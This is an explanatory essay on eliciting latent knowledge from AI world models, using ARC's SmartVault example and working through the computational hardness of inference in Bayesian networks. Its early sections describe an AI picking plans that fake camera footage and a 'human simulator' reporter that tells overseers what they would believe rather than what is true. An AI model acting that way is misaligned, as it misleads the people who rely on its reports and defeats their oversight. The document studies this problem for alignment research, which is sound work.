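# When answers are too costly to compute: intractable inference as a limit on extracting a model's knowledge

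## What does it take to answer a question from a model's world model?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that its ordinary output leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with what people want, set out the problem in December 2021. ARC assumes that the trained system contains a *world model*, a part that represents how the world works and is used to make predictions. For example, a system that predicts the pictures from a security camera may represent doors, cables and burglars, even though it outputs only pictures.

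Extracting such facts can take further computation, because some answers are not stored in the system's internal state. Finding them requires using the world model to reason from what the cameras show back to what caused it. For some world models, the work required by every known method of doing this grows extremely fast as the model gets larger. Computer scientists call such problems *intractable*. A system could therefore contain a good model of the world and still have no practical way to answer certain questions about it.

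### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system does it. The system's central model, the *predictor*, takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault performs those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences. Another model, trained on people's judgements of such videos, scores each prediction, and the vault performs the sequence with the best score.

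Some action sequences score well even though they lose the diamond. They might swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. These outcomes look the same as success on video, so nothing in the search rules them out. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any set of sensors. They also consider it dangerous for the owner to depend on adding more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

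They look to the predictor instead. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will show the diamond when the diamond is gone. They argue that it could hardly have done this unless something in its computation reflected the tampering. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the world model that nobody observes directly. They propose adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

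The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything that happens, any tampering is blatant, and the reporter learns to match the answers people give. The trouble is that two very different reporters pass this training equally well:

- The *direct translator* maps the predictor's own conclusions into human concepts. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is at that point, where a person thinks only of "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator runs through the points, finds the diamond, and picks the human category that fits.
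- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe on seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

On the easy cases people are right, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and get the same training score. Where people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher. When the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

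When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That difficulty would remain even with unlimited computation. The amount of computation required becomes a further difficulty when we consider how a predictor might reach its conclusions, which Christiano and colleagues do using a standard tool from probability theory.

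### A network small enough to work by hand

A *Bayesian network* is a directed graph of variables whose arrows never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, which is called its "parent". Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents. The probability of one complete state of the world is the product of the entries that match that state, one from each table, so the tables together define a single joint distribution over all the variables.

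A very small SmartVault needs three yes-or-no variables: whether a theft happens, whether someone fakes the camera feed, and whether the camera shows a diamond. Arrows run from the theft to the faking, and from both of these to the picture. Let the tables be as follows. A theft has probability 0.05. A thief fakes the feed half the time, and nobody else ever does. A fake feed always shows a diamond, and a genuine feed shows the truth. The joint distribution is then

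P(theft, faking, picture) = P(theft) × P(faking | theft) × P(picture | theft, faking),

where the upright bar means "given". Three yes-or-no variables allow eight combinations, and only three of these have a probability above zero.

| Theft? | Feed faked? | Camera shows a diamond? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 |
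| Yes | No | No | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 |

The camera shows a diamond in the first two rows, so the probability of that picture is 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. To find the probability of a theft given that the camera shows a diamond, keep those two rows, discard the third, and ask what share of the remaining probability belongs to a theft:

P(theft | camera shows diamond) = 0.025 / 0.975 ≈ 0.026.

So the reassuring picture lowers the chance of a theft only from 5% to about 2.6%, because half of all thieves arrange for exactly this picture.

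The same network shows how the two reporters differ. Suppose the predictor can tell from the planned actions that the feed will be a fake. Only the middle row is then possible, so the probability of a theft is 1. A direct translator reports this. A human simulator works from the picture of a diamond and a list of actions that no person can interpret, so it still answers that the diamond is probably safe.

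### Reasoning with the arrows and against them

The two calculations above run in opposite directions. Calculating the chance that the camera shows a diamond follows the arrows, from causes to effects, so we can estimate it by *forward sampling*. We randomly draw whether there is a theft, then whether there is faking, given the first result, and then the picture. Each variable requires one table lookup, so a computer can quickly generate a complete imaginary world, including the video, from a network of a million variables in a million lookups.

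Finding the chance of a theft given the picture means reasoning against the direction of the arrows. This is an example of *conditional inference*, which is computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that sampling from a Bayesian network is easy, since one can start at the top and work down, but that the distribution given an observation may be very hard to compute, because that requires working out what best explains the observation.

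The vault question took only one division to answer because the table of possible worlds was short. With 100 yes-or-no variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to list. Forward sampling avoids the list by generating many imaginary worlds and keeping those that match what the camera showed. This works well in the small vault, where about 975 of 1,000 runs match and about 25 of those contain a theft. But a real video is one particular sequence of pictures among an astronomical number, so a world model that samples freely might take longer than the age of the universe to produce that exact sequence once. Christiano and colleagues mention an encrypted message as the extreme case. Encrypting a text is fast, but inferring the original would be prohibitively difficult for an AI that sees only the encrypted version.

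Every entry in every table is available, and the entries determine the answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing information. Some networks avoid this difficulty because their structure makes conditional inference tractable, however many variables they contain.

A predictor may also do some of this backward reasoning to make its forecasts. In the version of the SmartVault that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, computes the joint distribution of everything else given these, and reads off its forecast for the second part. If that computation has already produced a probability for the theft, the reporter only has to find the number and translate it. If the predictor can make its forecasts without computing that probability, the reporter has to do the inference separately.

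### A test case for methods, not a theory of neural networks

Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the human as Bayesian networks, but they do not think that large neural networks or people actually reason this way. They expect any real predictor to reason in a "messy and complicated way", with rules of thumb, different models for different situations and algorithms no one has thought of.

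ARC uses Bayesian networks because its method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable situation in which it would fail. ARC wanted a method that works however the predictor happens to reason. A predictor that does inference in a Bayesian network is logically and physically possible, so a method that fails on one doesn't meet that standard, however unlikely such a predictor may be. ARC adds that realistic systems probably do something similar some of the time, and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier, though it may delay the problem until systems are larger. As a caricature, a method that copes with Bayesian networks of up to 10⁹ parameters might cope with messy systems of up to 10¹², because most of the parameters in a messy system do not belong to one big probabilistic model.

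This is a sound way to test a proposed method. If conditional inference in Bayesian networks is hard, a method meant to work for every possible predictor has to account for that difficulty. It does not follow that any particular trained network contains hard questions. To establish that, someone would have to show that the network represents something with the same structure that makes inference hard, and that answering the questions people care about involves that structure.

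### What a solution may cost

With unlimited computing power, intractability would not matter: list all the possible worlds, discard those that contradict the video, and add up the rest. It matters because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to be *competitive*, which means that it adds only modestly to the cost of training and running the predictor. They compare it with an "unaligned benchmark", the same kind of system trained with no attempt to make it answer honestly, and set these conditions:

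- Training the system together with its reporter takes a similar amount of computation to training the benchmark.
- The finished system runs in similar time.
- When nobody asks it anything, its *loss* (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is similar to the benchmark's.
- When somebody does ask a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

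They don't quantify "similar." Elsewhere they say the extra computation should be small and ideally grow more slowly than the benchmark's computation, so that the relative overhead shrinks as systems get bigger.

The motive for these limits is economic. If a search over incomprehensible plans turns out to be very effective, someone will have strong incentives to deploy it, and a safe version that costs far more may not get used. The limits also count against one proposal, which is to have AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned, until they can judge its plans for themselves. Christiano and colleagues consider this a failure in the worst case, partly because training such assistants could take much more computation than training the predictor did.

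### What "hard" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. One example is computing the determinant of a square table of numbers, which the elimination method taught in school does in polynomial time. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group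 of 300. *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has. One example is computing the permanent, which Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The permanent has the determinant's formula without the minus signs. If a table of zeros and ones records which worker can do which job, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

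A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as every counting problem in #P. Counting matters because computing a probability means summing over many possible worlds, which can be far harder than finding one that fits. For example, we can quickly check whether the workers and jobs can be matched at all, but there is no known fast way to count the matchings exactly.

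These labels assume that P and NP are different, which almost every expert accepts but nobody has proved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in this at 96%, shortly after AI systems had proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. That result does not settle whether P and NP are different. A hard problem also does not necessarily take exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of making a certain kind of logical formula true, requires exponential time. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm can even count the solutions in slightly less than exponential time, though this is still far more than polynomial. Hardness results concern a problem's worst cases, so P and NP could well be different while practical software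 copes well with the instances people care about, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity.

### Cost and knowledge

Two questions about the SmartVault are easy to confuse. The first is how much computation a truthful reporter needs to extract an answer, beyond what the predictor has already done, and whether any method can supply it within the competitive limits. This is a question for mathematics and experiment. The second is what counts as something the model knows. In the three-variable vault, the tables determined the figure of 2.6% before anyone did the division, and it seems harmless to say that a model with those tables knows it. In a network with a million variables, the tables determine the corresponding figure just as firmly, but there may be no computer that could ever work it out.

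The last condition for a solution depends on the second question, because it forbids only answers that the system "knows" to be worse. If a fact that can't feasibly be computed from the world model counts as known, a reporter that misses it has failed, and a competitive solution may be impossible. Otherwise, the reporter has met the requirements, but the diamond may still be gone. Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria for knowledge but no formal definition. They expected the failures of existing methods to be clear enough without one.

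## Why is inference in a Bayesian network hard, and when is it not?

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that conditional inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns any logical formula into a network in which one probability shows whether some choice of values makes the formula true.

### Turning a formula into a network

Consider the formula

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

Each of the three variables is either true (1) or false (0). The bracketed parts are *clauses*, and an assignment of values *satisfies* the formula if it makes every clause true. We build the network as follows.

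- Each variable becomes a node with no parents, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
- Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the variables in that clause. Its table contains only zeros and ones, so the node equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false.
- A chain of AND nodes joins the clauses. The first equals 1 if the first two clauses are true, the next equals 1 if the first AND node does and the third clause is true, and so on. The last node in the chain, Y, equals 1 exactly when the whole formula is true.

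With only two clauses, Y is the only AND node. A University of Illinois lecture uses the same construction for 3-SAT, where each clause has three variables. Chaining the AND nodes keeps the network small. A single AND node with 4,000 clauses as its parents would need a table with 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ rows, while each node in the chain needs only four rows. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 three-variable clauses, the tables have about 49,000 rows in total.

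The eight assignments in the example each have probability 1/8:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ or not x₂ | x₂ or x₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so P(Y = 1) = 4/8 = 1/2. If we observe that Y = 1, only those four remain possible, and they are equally likely. Three of them have x₁ = 1, so P(x₁ = 1 | Y = 1) = 3/4, up from 1/2 before the observation.

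In general, a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ equally likely assignments, and

P(Y = 1) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ.

The probability that Y = 1 is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so even deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard. Forward sampling doesn't help, even though it follows the arrows to Y. If only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments satisfies the formula, sampling will almost certainly give Y = 0 every time, just as it would if none did.

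Computing P(Y = 1) exactly is #P-hard, because multiplying it by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that counting these assignments is intractable even for many restricted kinds of formula, and that for most of those kinds, approximating the count is intractable too. The formula in the example above is of a restricted kind, because none of its clauses has more than two variables. A computer can quickly find a satisfying assignment for such a formula if there is one, but counting all of them is still #P-hard.

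A small change to the question can also make it easier to answer. When the number of variables per clause has a fixed limit, computing the exact fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula is #P-hard, but deciding whether that fraction is at least half takes only linear time.

### Looking for the best explanation

The SmartVault's owner might settle for the most likely story of what happened, without any probabilities. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) surveys two versions of this problem. The *most probable explanation* (MPE) is the most probable assignment of values to all the unobserved variables together. *Partial MAP* (maximum a posteriori) involves finding the most probable values of a chosen set of variables while summing over the other unobserved variables.

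The MPE and partial MAP can disagree. Suppose that, given the video, one story without a theft has probability 0.1, and 900 different stories with a theft have probability 0.001 each. The MPE is the story without a theft. But the stories with a theft have a total probability of 0.9, so the partial MAP for the single variable "theft" is that a theft occurred. An owner who wants to know whether the diamond is safe needs this total probability.

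That sum makes partial MAP harder. A computer can check whether a complete explanation and the evidence have a joint probability above some threshold by multiplying one entry from each table. Deciding whether such an explanation exists is therefore in NP, and Kwisthout uses the formula network to prove that it is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard). Shimony had already proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding the best complete explanation is NP-hard, and the result holds even if no variable has more than two parents or two children. For partial MAP, checking a single candidate requires a sum over exponentially many worlds. Partial MAP's complexity class, NP^PP, combines searching for a candidate with this kind of counting.

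Finding a good explanation instead of the best one is still hard. In the formula network with Y = 1 observed, every explanation with a probability above zero contains a satisfying assignment, so finding any possible explanation is as hard as satisfiability. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation even a trillionth as probable as the best one. Kwisthout uses this result to argue against cognitive scientists who accept that such inference is NP-hard but assume that the mind approximates it.

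Finding the best explanation is easy when the joint probability of the explanation and the evidence is high. An algorithm can go through the variables from causes to effects, keeping a list of partial explanations and dropping any whose probability falls below some threshold q. Because the partial explanations exclude one another, at most 1/q of them remain at any stage. But the joint probability is tiny for any detailed video. It can be tiny even when the evidence makes the explanation certain. For example, if a formula has 1,000 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, that assignment is certain once we observe Y = 1, but its joint probability with Y = 1 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

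The logarithm of the probability is a more forgiving target, and the Unique Games Conjecture is relevant to it. One example is a network built from a set of points, with lines joining some pairs. Each point is a fair coin. Each line is an observed node that equals 1 with probability 0.9 if its two coins differ and 0.1 if they match. If every line node equals 1, the most probable arrangement of coins has the most lines between differing coins. Finding it is an NP-hard problem called Max Cut. Each additional line between differing coins makes the arrangement nine times as probable, so the logarithm of the probability increases linearly with the number of such lines.

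In 1995, Goemans and Williamson found an efficient algorithm that guarantees, on average over its random choices, about 0.878 of the best possible number of lines. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson discussed in a post called *The Mathocalypse*. The proof implies that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. A guarantee of 0.878 is weak for someone who wants a probable story. If the best arrangement has 845 such lines, the algorithm may return one with 742, which is 9¹⁰³ (roughly 10⁹⁸) times less probable.

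### Approximate probabilities

When no variables have been observed, it is easy to estimate a probability roughly. About 26,500 runs of forward sampling will estimate P(Y = 1) to within an *absolute* error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, however large the network is. Estimating it to within a small *relative* error, such as a factor of 1.01 either way, is much harder when the probability is small, because it requires distinguishing a value such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ from zero.

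Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability conditional on an observation is NP-hard for relative error and even for absolute error. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that randomised algorithms cannot do it efficiently either, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which complexity theorists do not expect.

A small change to the formula network shows why. Add another fair coin, z, and let the new output Y′ equal 1 in two situations: either z = 1 and the original formula is true, or z = 0 and all the original variables equal 1. If k assignments satisfy the original formula, Y′ = 1 can come about in k ways with z = 1 and in one way with z = 0. All of these are equally likely, so

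P(z = 1 | Y′ = 1) = k / (k + 1).

For the example formula, k = 4 and the probability is 0.8. For an unsatisfiable formula it is 0, and for any satisfiable formula it is at least 1/2, so a method whose estimates are always within 0.2 of the true probability would decide satisfiability. We can widen the gap by adding 20 more coins, which may land either way if z = 1 but must all equal 1 if z = 0. This multiplies the k ways by about a million, so the probability is either 0 or above 0.999999. A program that always answers "one half" is never wrong by more than 1/2. With enough extra coins, the same argument shows that no efficient method can guarantee a smaller constant error unless P = NP.

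*Rejection sampling*, which keeps only the imaginary worlds that match the evidence, has the same difficulty. Suppose the evidence is 40 yes-or-no readings, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, so its probability is 2⁻⁴⁰. The method then needs an average of 2⁴⁰ runs, about 1.1 trillion, to get one match, which takes almost 13 days at a million runs per second. Collecting 1,000 matches, enough to estimate a probability to within a few percentage points, takes about 35 years. With 100 such readings, the first match would take about 40 quadrillion years.

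*Likelihood weighting* keeps every sampled world. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values, samples the rest, and weights each world by the probability that it would have produced the observations. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, proved that a variant of this method is fast if no conditional probability in the network is arbitrarily close to zero. They also gave a deterministic version, which is slower but still takes less than exponential time when the network is not too deep.

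Huggins states the condition in terms of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's table gives to the same value. A sensor that reads "closed" with probability 0.9 when a door is closed and 0.3 when it is open has a ratio of 3 for that reading. The largest such ratio in the network must not grow faster than a polynomial in the network's size. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013) points out that, for sampling, only the observed variables and those in the question have to meet this condition. The formula network violates the condition because its clause and AND nodes have tables of zeros and ones, which make the ratio infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy" and that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random.

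That conclusion holds only when there are few observations. Each observation can multiply the weight of one world relative to another by its ratio, so 40 readings with a ratio of 2 can spread the weights over a factor of 2⁴⁰. With enough observations, random sensors can replace deterministic nodes. We can replace each clause node with many sensors that equal 1 with probability 2/3 if the clause is true and 1/3 if it is false. If all the sensors equal 1, each sensor on a clause halves the weight of assignments that violate it, relative to those that satisfy it. With twice as many sensors per clause as there are variables, all the violating assignments together have almost no weight. The network with the extra coin z is still hard after this change, because its formula also breaks down into small clauses, even though no table now contains a probability below 1/3. A camera that records millions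 of noisy pixels is closer to this situation than to a network with one observation.

Even where sampling is fast, greater precision takes much more computation. According to *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023), the running time of Dagum and Luby's method grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and not as a power of log(1/ε). For ordinary sampling, the number of runs grows with 1/ε², so each additional decimal place takes 100 times as many runs. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) found that approximation also takes polynomial time in networks whose variables depend only weakly on one another, although exact inference there is still NP-hard.

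### Networks with a simple structure

Exact inference can also be fast, even in large networks with extreme probabilities, if the graph has the right shape. The standard method, *variable elimination*, sums out one variable at a time instead of listing whole worlds. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, for instance, the probability of a value of X₃ is

P(x₃) = Σ P(x₃ | x₂) × [ Σ P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₁) ],

where the inner sum runs over the values of X₁ and the outer sum over those of X₂. The inner sum produces a table with one number for each value of X₂. After that we can forget X₁. Each further link in the chain takes four multiplications if the variables are yes-or-no, so a chain of 900 variables takes about 3,600, although it has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible worlds. Observations cause no difficulty, since we simply leave out the values that contradict them.

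Suppose 900 variables form a 30 by 30 grid, where each depends on its neighbours above and to the left. If we eliminate them row by row, the boundary between the eliminated variables and the rest is always 30 variables long. The method has to store a number for every combination of values those 30 variables can take.

*Treewidth* measures this difference. It is defined on the graph obtained by dropping the directions of the arrows and joining any two parents that share a child. Eliminating a variable from this graph removes it and joins all its remaining neighbours to one another. For each order of eliminating all the variables, take the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated. The treewidth is the smallest such number over all orders. A chain has treewidth 1, and so does any tree in which each variable has at most one parent. The 30 by 30 grid has treewidth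 30. For yes-or-no variables, the work is roughly the number of variables times 2^(treewidth + 1).

| Network | Treewidth | Multiplications | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 900 | 1 | 3,600 | 4 millionths of a second |
| Grid, 30 by 30 | 30 | 1.9 × 10¹² | half an hour |
| Chain of 10,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 40 millionths of a second |
| Grid, 100 by 100 | 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁷ years |

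People who build networks by hand often try to keep treewidth low by giving each variable few parents. This is not enough, since the grid has high treewidth even though none of its variables has more than two parents.

Low treewidth makes conditional inference easy, but it doesn't help with every task. Kwisthout reports that partial MAP stays NP-complete even on *polytrees*, networks with no loops when we ignore the directions of the arrows. Valtorta and Loveland (1992), in *On the Complexity of Belief Network Synthesis and Refinement*, proved that choosing the numbers in a network's tables to match given test cases can also be NP-hard, even when the network is a simple tree, and even if an approximate match is enough.

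### Is low treewidth necessary?

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, tried to prove a converse, that no general algorithm can be efficient on networks of high treewidth. They started from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that every listed pair has a permitted combination. A theorem by Dániel Marx limits how fast an algorithm can solve such problems when the graph of constraints has high treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues turned each constraint problem into a Bayesian network, much as we did with the formula above.

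A single AND node over all the constraints would connect them all and raise the treewidth enormously, and a balanced tree of AND nodes could also raise it a lot. Kwisthout and colleagues instead arranged the AND nodes to follow the structure of the original problem, which raised the treewidth by at most three. The hardness of the resulting network therefore comes from the constraints and not from the way the nodes combine them. They concluded that, on a network described by B bits with treewidth w, the running time of any general algorithm must grow roughly like B to the power w/log w, even allowing for any additional factor that depends only on the graph.

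This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, which OpenAI's algorithm refuted in October 2026. The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues is still correct, but it no longer rules anything out. The algorithm also shows that variable elimination is not always the fastest method. It can count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, and so compute P(Y = 1) in the formula's network, in less than exponential time. Elimination takes exponential time on some of these networks because their treewidth is proportional to the number of variables.

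If the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails, Cooper's theorem is unaffected, because it needs only P ≠ NP. A weaker form of the converse also still holds. Complexity theorists commonly assume that no algorithm finds k mutual friends among N people on Facebook in time f(k) × Nᶜ, with the same power c for every k, and a failure of the hypothesis would not by itself overturn this assumption. We can write the search as inference in a network with one variable for each friend we want to find, and with the N people as its possible values. The graph of this network depends only on k, so under this assumption the power of N in the running time must still grow as the graph becomes more complicated, although we can no longer say that it grows almost in proportion to treewidth.

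Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether some structure other than low treewidth could also make inference fast. It can in one important case, when the network of coins and observed lines from the Max Cut example can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. A large grid is one such network. Physicists found in the 1960s how to compute the probability of such observations exactly in polynomial time, by reducing the sum over all worlds to a determinant. Their method depends on subtraction, which variable elimination never uses, and this raises the question of how much subtraction could help with inference in general.

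### Small arithmetic circuits

The two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 answer part of that question. They prove that no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent. An *arithmetic circuit* is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications applied to input numbers and constants. It can also subtract, by multiplying by −1. To connect this theorem to inference, we need a network in which the probability of the evidence is a permanent.

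Suppose there are n workers and n jobs. Worker i independently chooses job j with probability pᵢⱼ, or stays idle with the remaining probability. For each pair of workers, add a node that equals 1 if both have chosen a job and the jobs are different. This takes n(n − 1)/2 additional nodes, each with a table of (n + 1)² rows, so the network is small. Now observe that all these nodes equal 1, which means that every job has exactly one worker. For two workers this has probability

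p₁₁p₂₂ + p₁₂p₂₁.

If the first worker chooses the two jobs with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and the second with 0.4 and 0.4, the probability that each job gets one worker is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32. For n workers and n jobs, let pᵢⱼ be the probability that worker i chooses job j. To find the probability that each job gets one worker, multiply the pᵢⱼ for each way of matching workers to jobs, then add the products. This sum is the network's *evidence polynomial*, and it equals the permanent of the table of the pᵢⱼ.

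A circuit that gives the right probability for every worker network also computes the permanent for all numbers, even though inference only requires it to be right for genuine probabilities. Because a worker can stay idle, their job probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so we can vary all of them freely within a small range. Two polynomials that agree throughout such a range are identical. If VP ≠ VNP, the permanent has no small circuit, so inference in these networks has none either.

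Allowing division doesn't make a small circuit possible, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from a circuit for a polynomial like this one with only a modest increase in size. The conditional probabilities in this network can't have small circuits either. Multiplying n of them gives the probability of one particular matching given the evidence, and from that we could recover the permanent with one division.

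In 1982, Jerrum and Snir proved a much stronger result for methods that never subtract. Circuits without subtraction need n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) multiplications to compute the permanent, which is about 6 × 10³¹ for 100 workers. This applies to variable elimination and to methods that compile a network once into a circuit that only adds and multiplies its table entries. But Jerrum and Snir also found that a polynomial listing the spanning trees of a graph takes exponentially many operations without subtraction and only polynomially many with it. Until November 2026, nobody could rule out that subtraction would give a similar reduction for the worker network.

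The new bounds are much weaker than those of Jerrum and Snir. Aaronson gives the required circuit size as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) in Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) in OpenAI's, while the best known circuits have a size of about 2ⁿ. If the constant factor hidden by Ω were 1, Anthropic's bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about 500,000 operations, fewer than the million entries in the table. The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it gives no useful figure for a network of any particular size. It is still far stronger than what was known in the summer. One result that excited Aaronson in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) was a lower bound for the permanent that grows only slightly faster than n².

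Unlike an arithmetic circuit, an ordinary program can read the individual bits of its inputs, compare numbers, and branch on the result. It can also use shortcuts that work only for zeros and ones, whereas a circuit must produce the right formula for all numbers (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). Gil concludes in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (2026) that if P = NP, some trick with bits must compute permanents faster than any method based on addition and multiplication. Nobody has found such a trick or proved that none exists.

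Cooper's theorem, Dagum and Luby's theorem and the hardness of finding explanations all still depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks that settling P versus NP will take new mathematical methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). For the worker network, we now know without any assumption that small exact circuits do not exist. Approximation is easier even there, because Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found a randomised algorithm in 2001 that approximates the permanent of any table of non-negative numbers in polynomial time, to any chosen relative error.

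### Worst cases and typical cases

These hardness results are all about worst cases, so they do not imply that any particular network is hard, or that most are. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables. The difficulty of a random 3-SAT formula depends strongly on its ratio of clauses to variables. Formulas with few clauses per variable are usually easy to satisfy, and the hardest tend to have about 4.3, the ratio at which random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

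Programs that solve satisfiability problems can also help with probabilities. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty et al. (2019) argue that, for someone who can already solve NP problems, only one class of relaxations provably makes exact inference easier: accepting an answer that is within a chosen factor of the truth with high probability. Algorithms of this kind count solutions approximately by adding random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, and using a satisfiability program to find how many constraints it takes until only a few are left. Where such programs work well, approximate counting can too, although the exact count may still be infeasible to compute.

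The hard cases in the formula network are also rare in any world that follows the network's probabilities. If P(Y = 1) is one in a thousand, rejection sampling finds a match about once every thousand runs, so inference given Y = 1 takes little compute. Inference is hard only if P(Y = 1) is extremely small, but then Y = 1 almost never occurs in such a world, and somebody who learns about the world by watching it will hardly ever need the answer. A neural network that learns to answer typical questions, as in amortised inference, could ignore these cases and lose very little accuracy.

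This argument fails for detailed observations. Every particular video is extremely improbable, yet the camera always records one. NP-hardness does not settle whether inference is hard for the videos that usually occur, which is a question of *average-case* hardness. Encryption needs average-case hardness, because a code that is hard to break only for a few unusual messages is not secure. If secure encryption exists, some networks produce hard evidence nearly every time they run. But nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies that secure encryption exists.

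## Can a model predict well while questions about its world stay hard?

A model can forecast well with little computation even when some questions about its world are intractable, because good forecasts do not always require the answers to those questions. Encryption is the clearest example.

### Encrypted messages

Suppose someone in the SmartVault types a message, a machine encrypts it with a random secret key, and the camera films the encrypted text on a screen. A world model can represent every step. A computer can simulate the scene by sampling a message and a key, running the cipher and rendering the picture. But to recover the message from a real video, it would have to work backward from the encrypted text.

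Cryptographers describe this asymmetry with *one-way functions*. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but no efficient algorithm given only f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Negligible means that the probability falls faster than 1/nᶜ for every power c, where n is the length of x. Because x is random, this is an average-case condition. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, since multiplication is fast and no published algorithm for ordinary computers recovers the primes efficiently. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP, and a short key can protect a long message.

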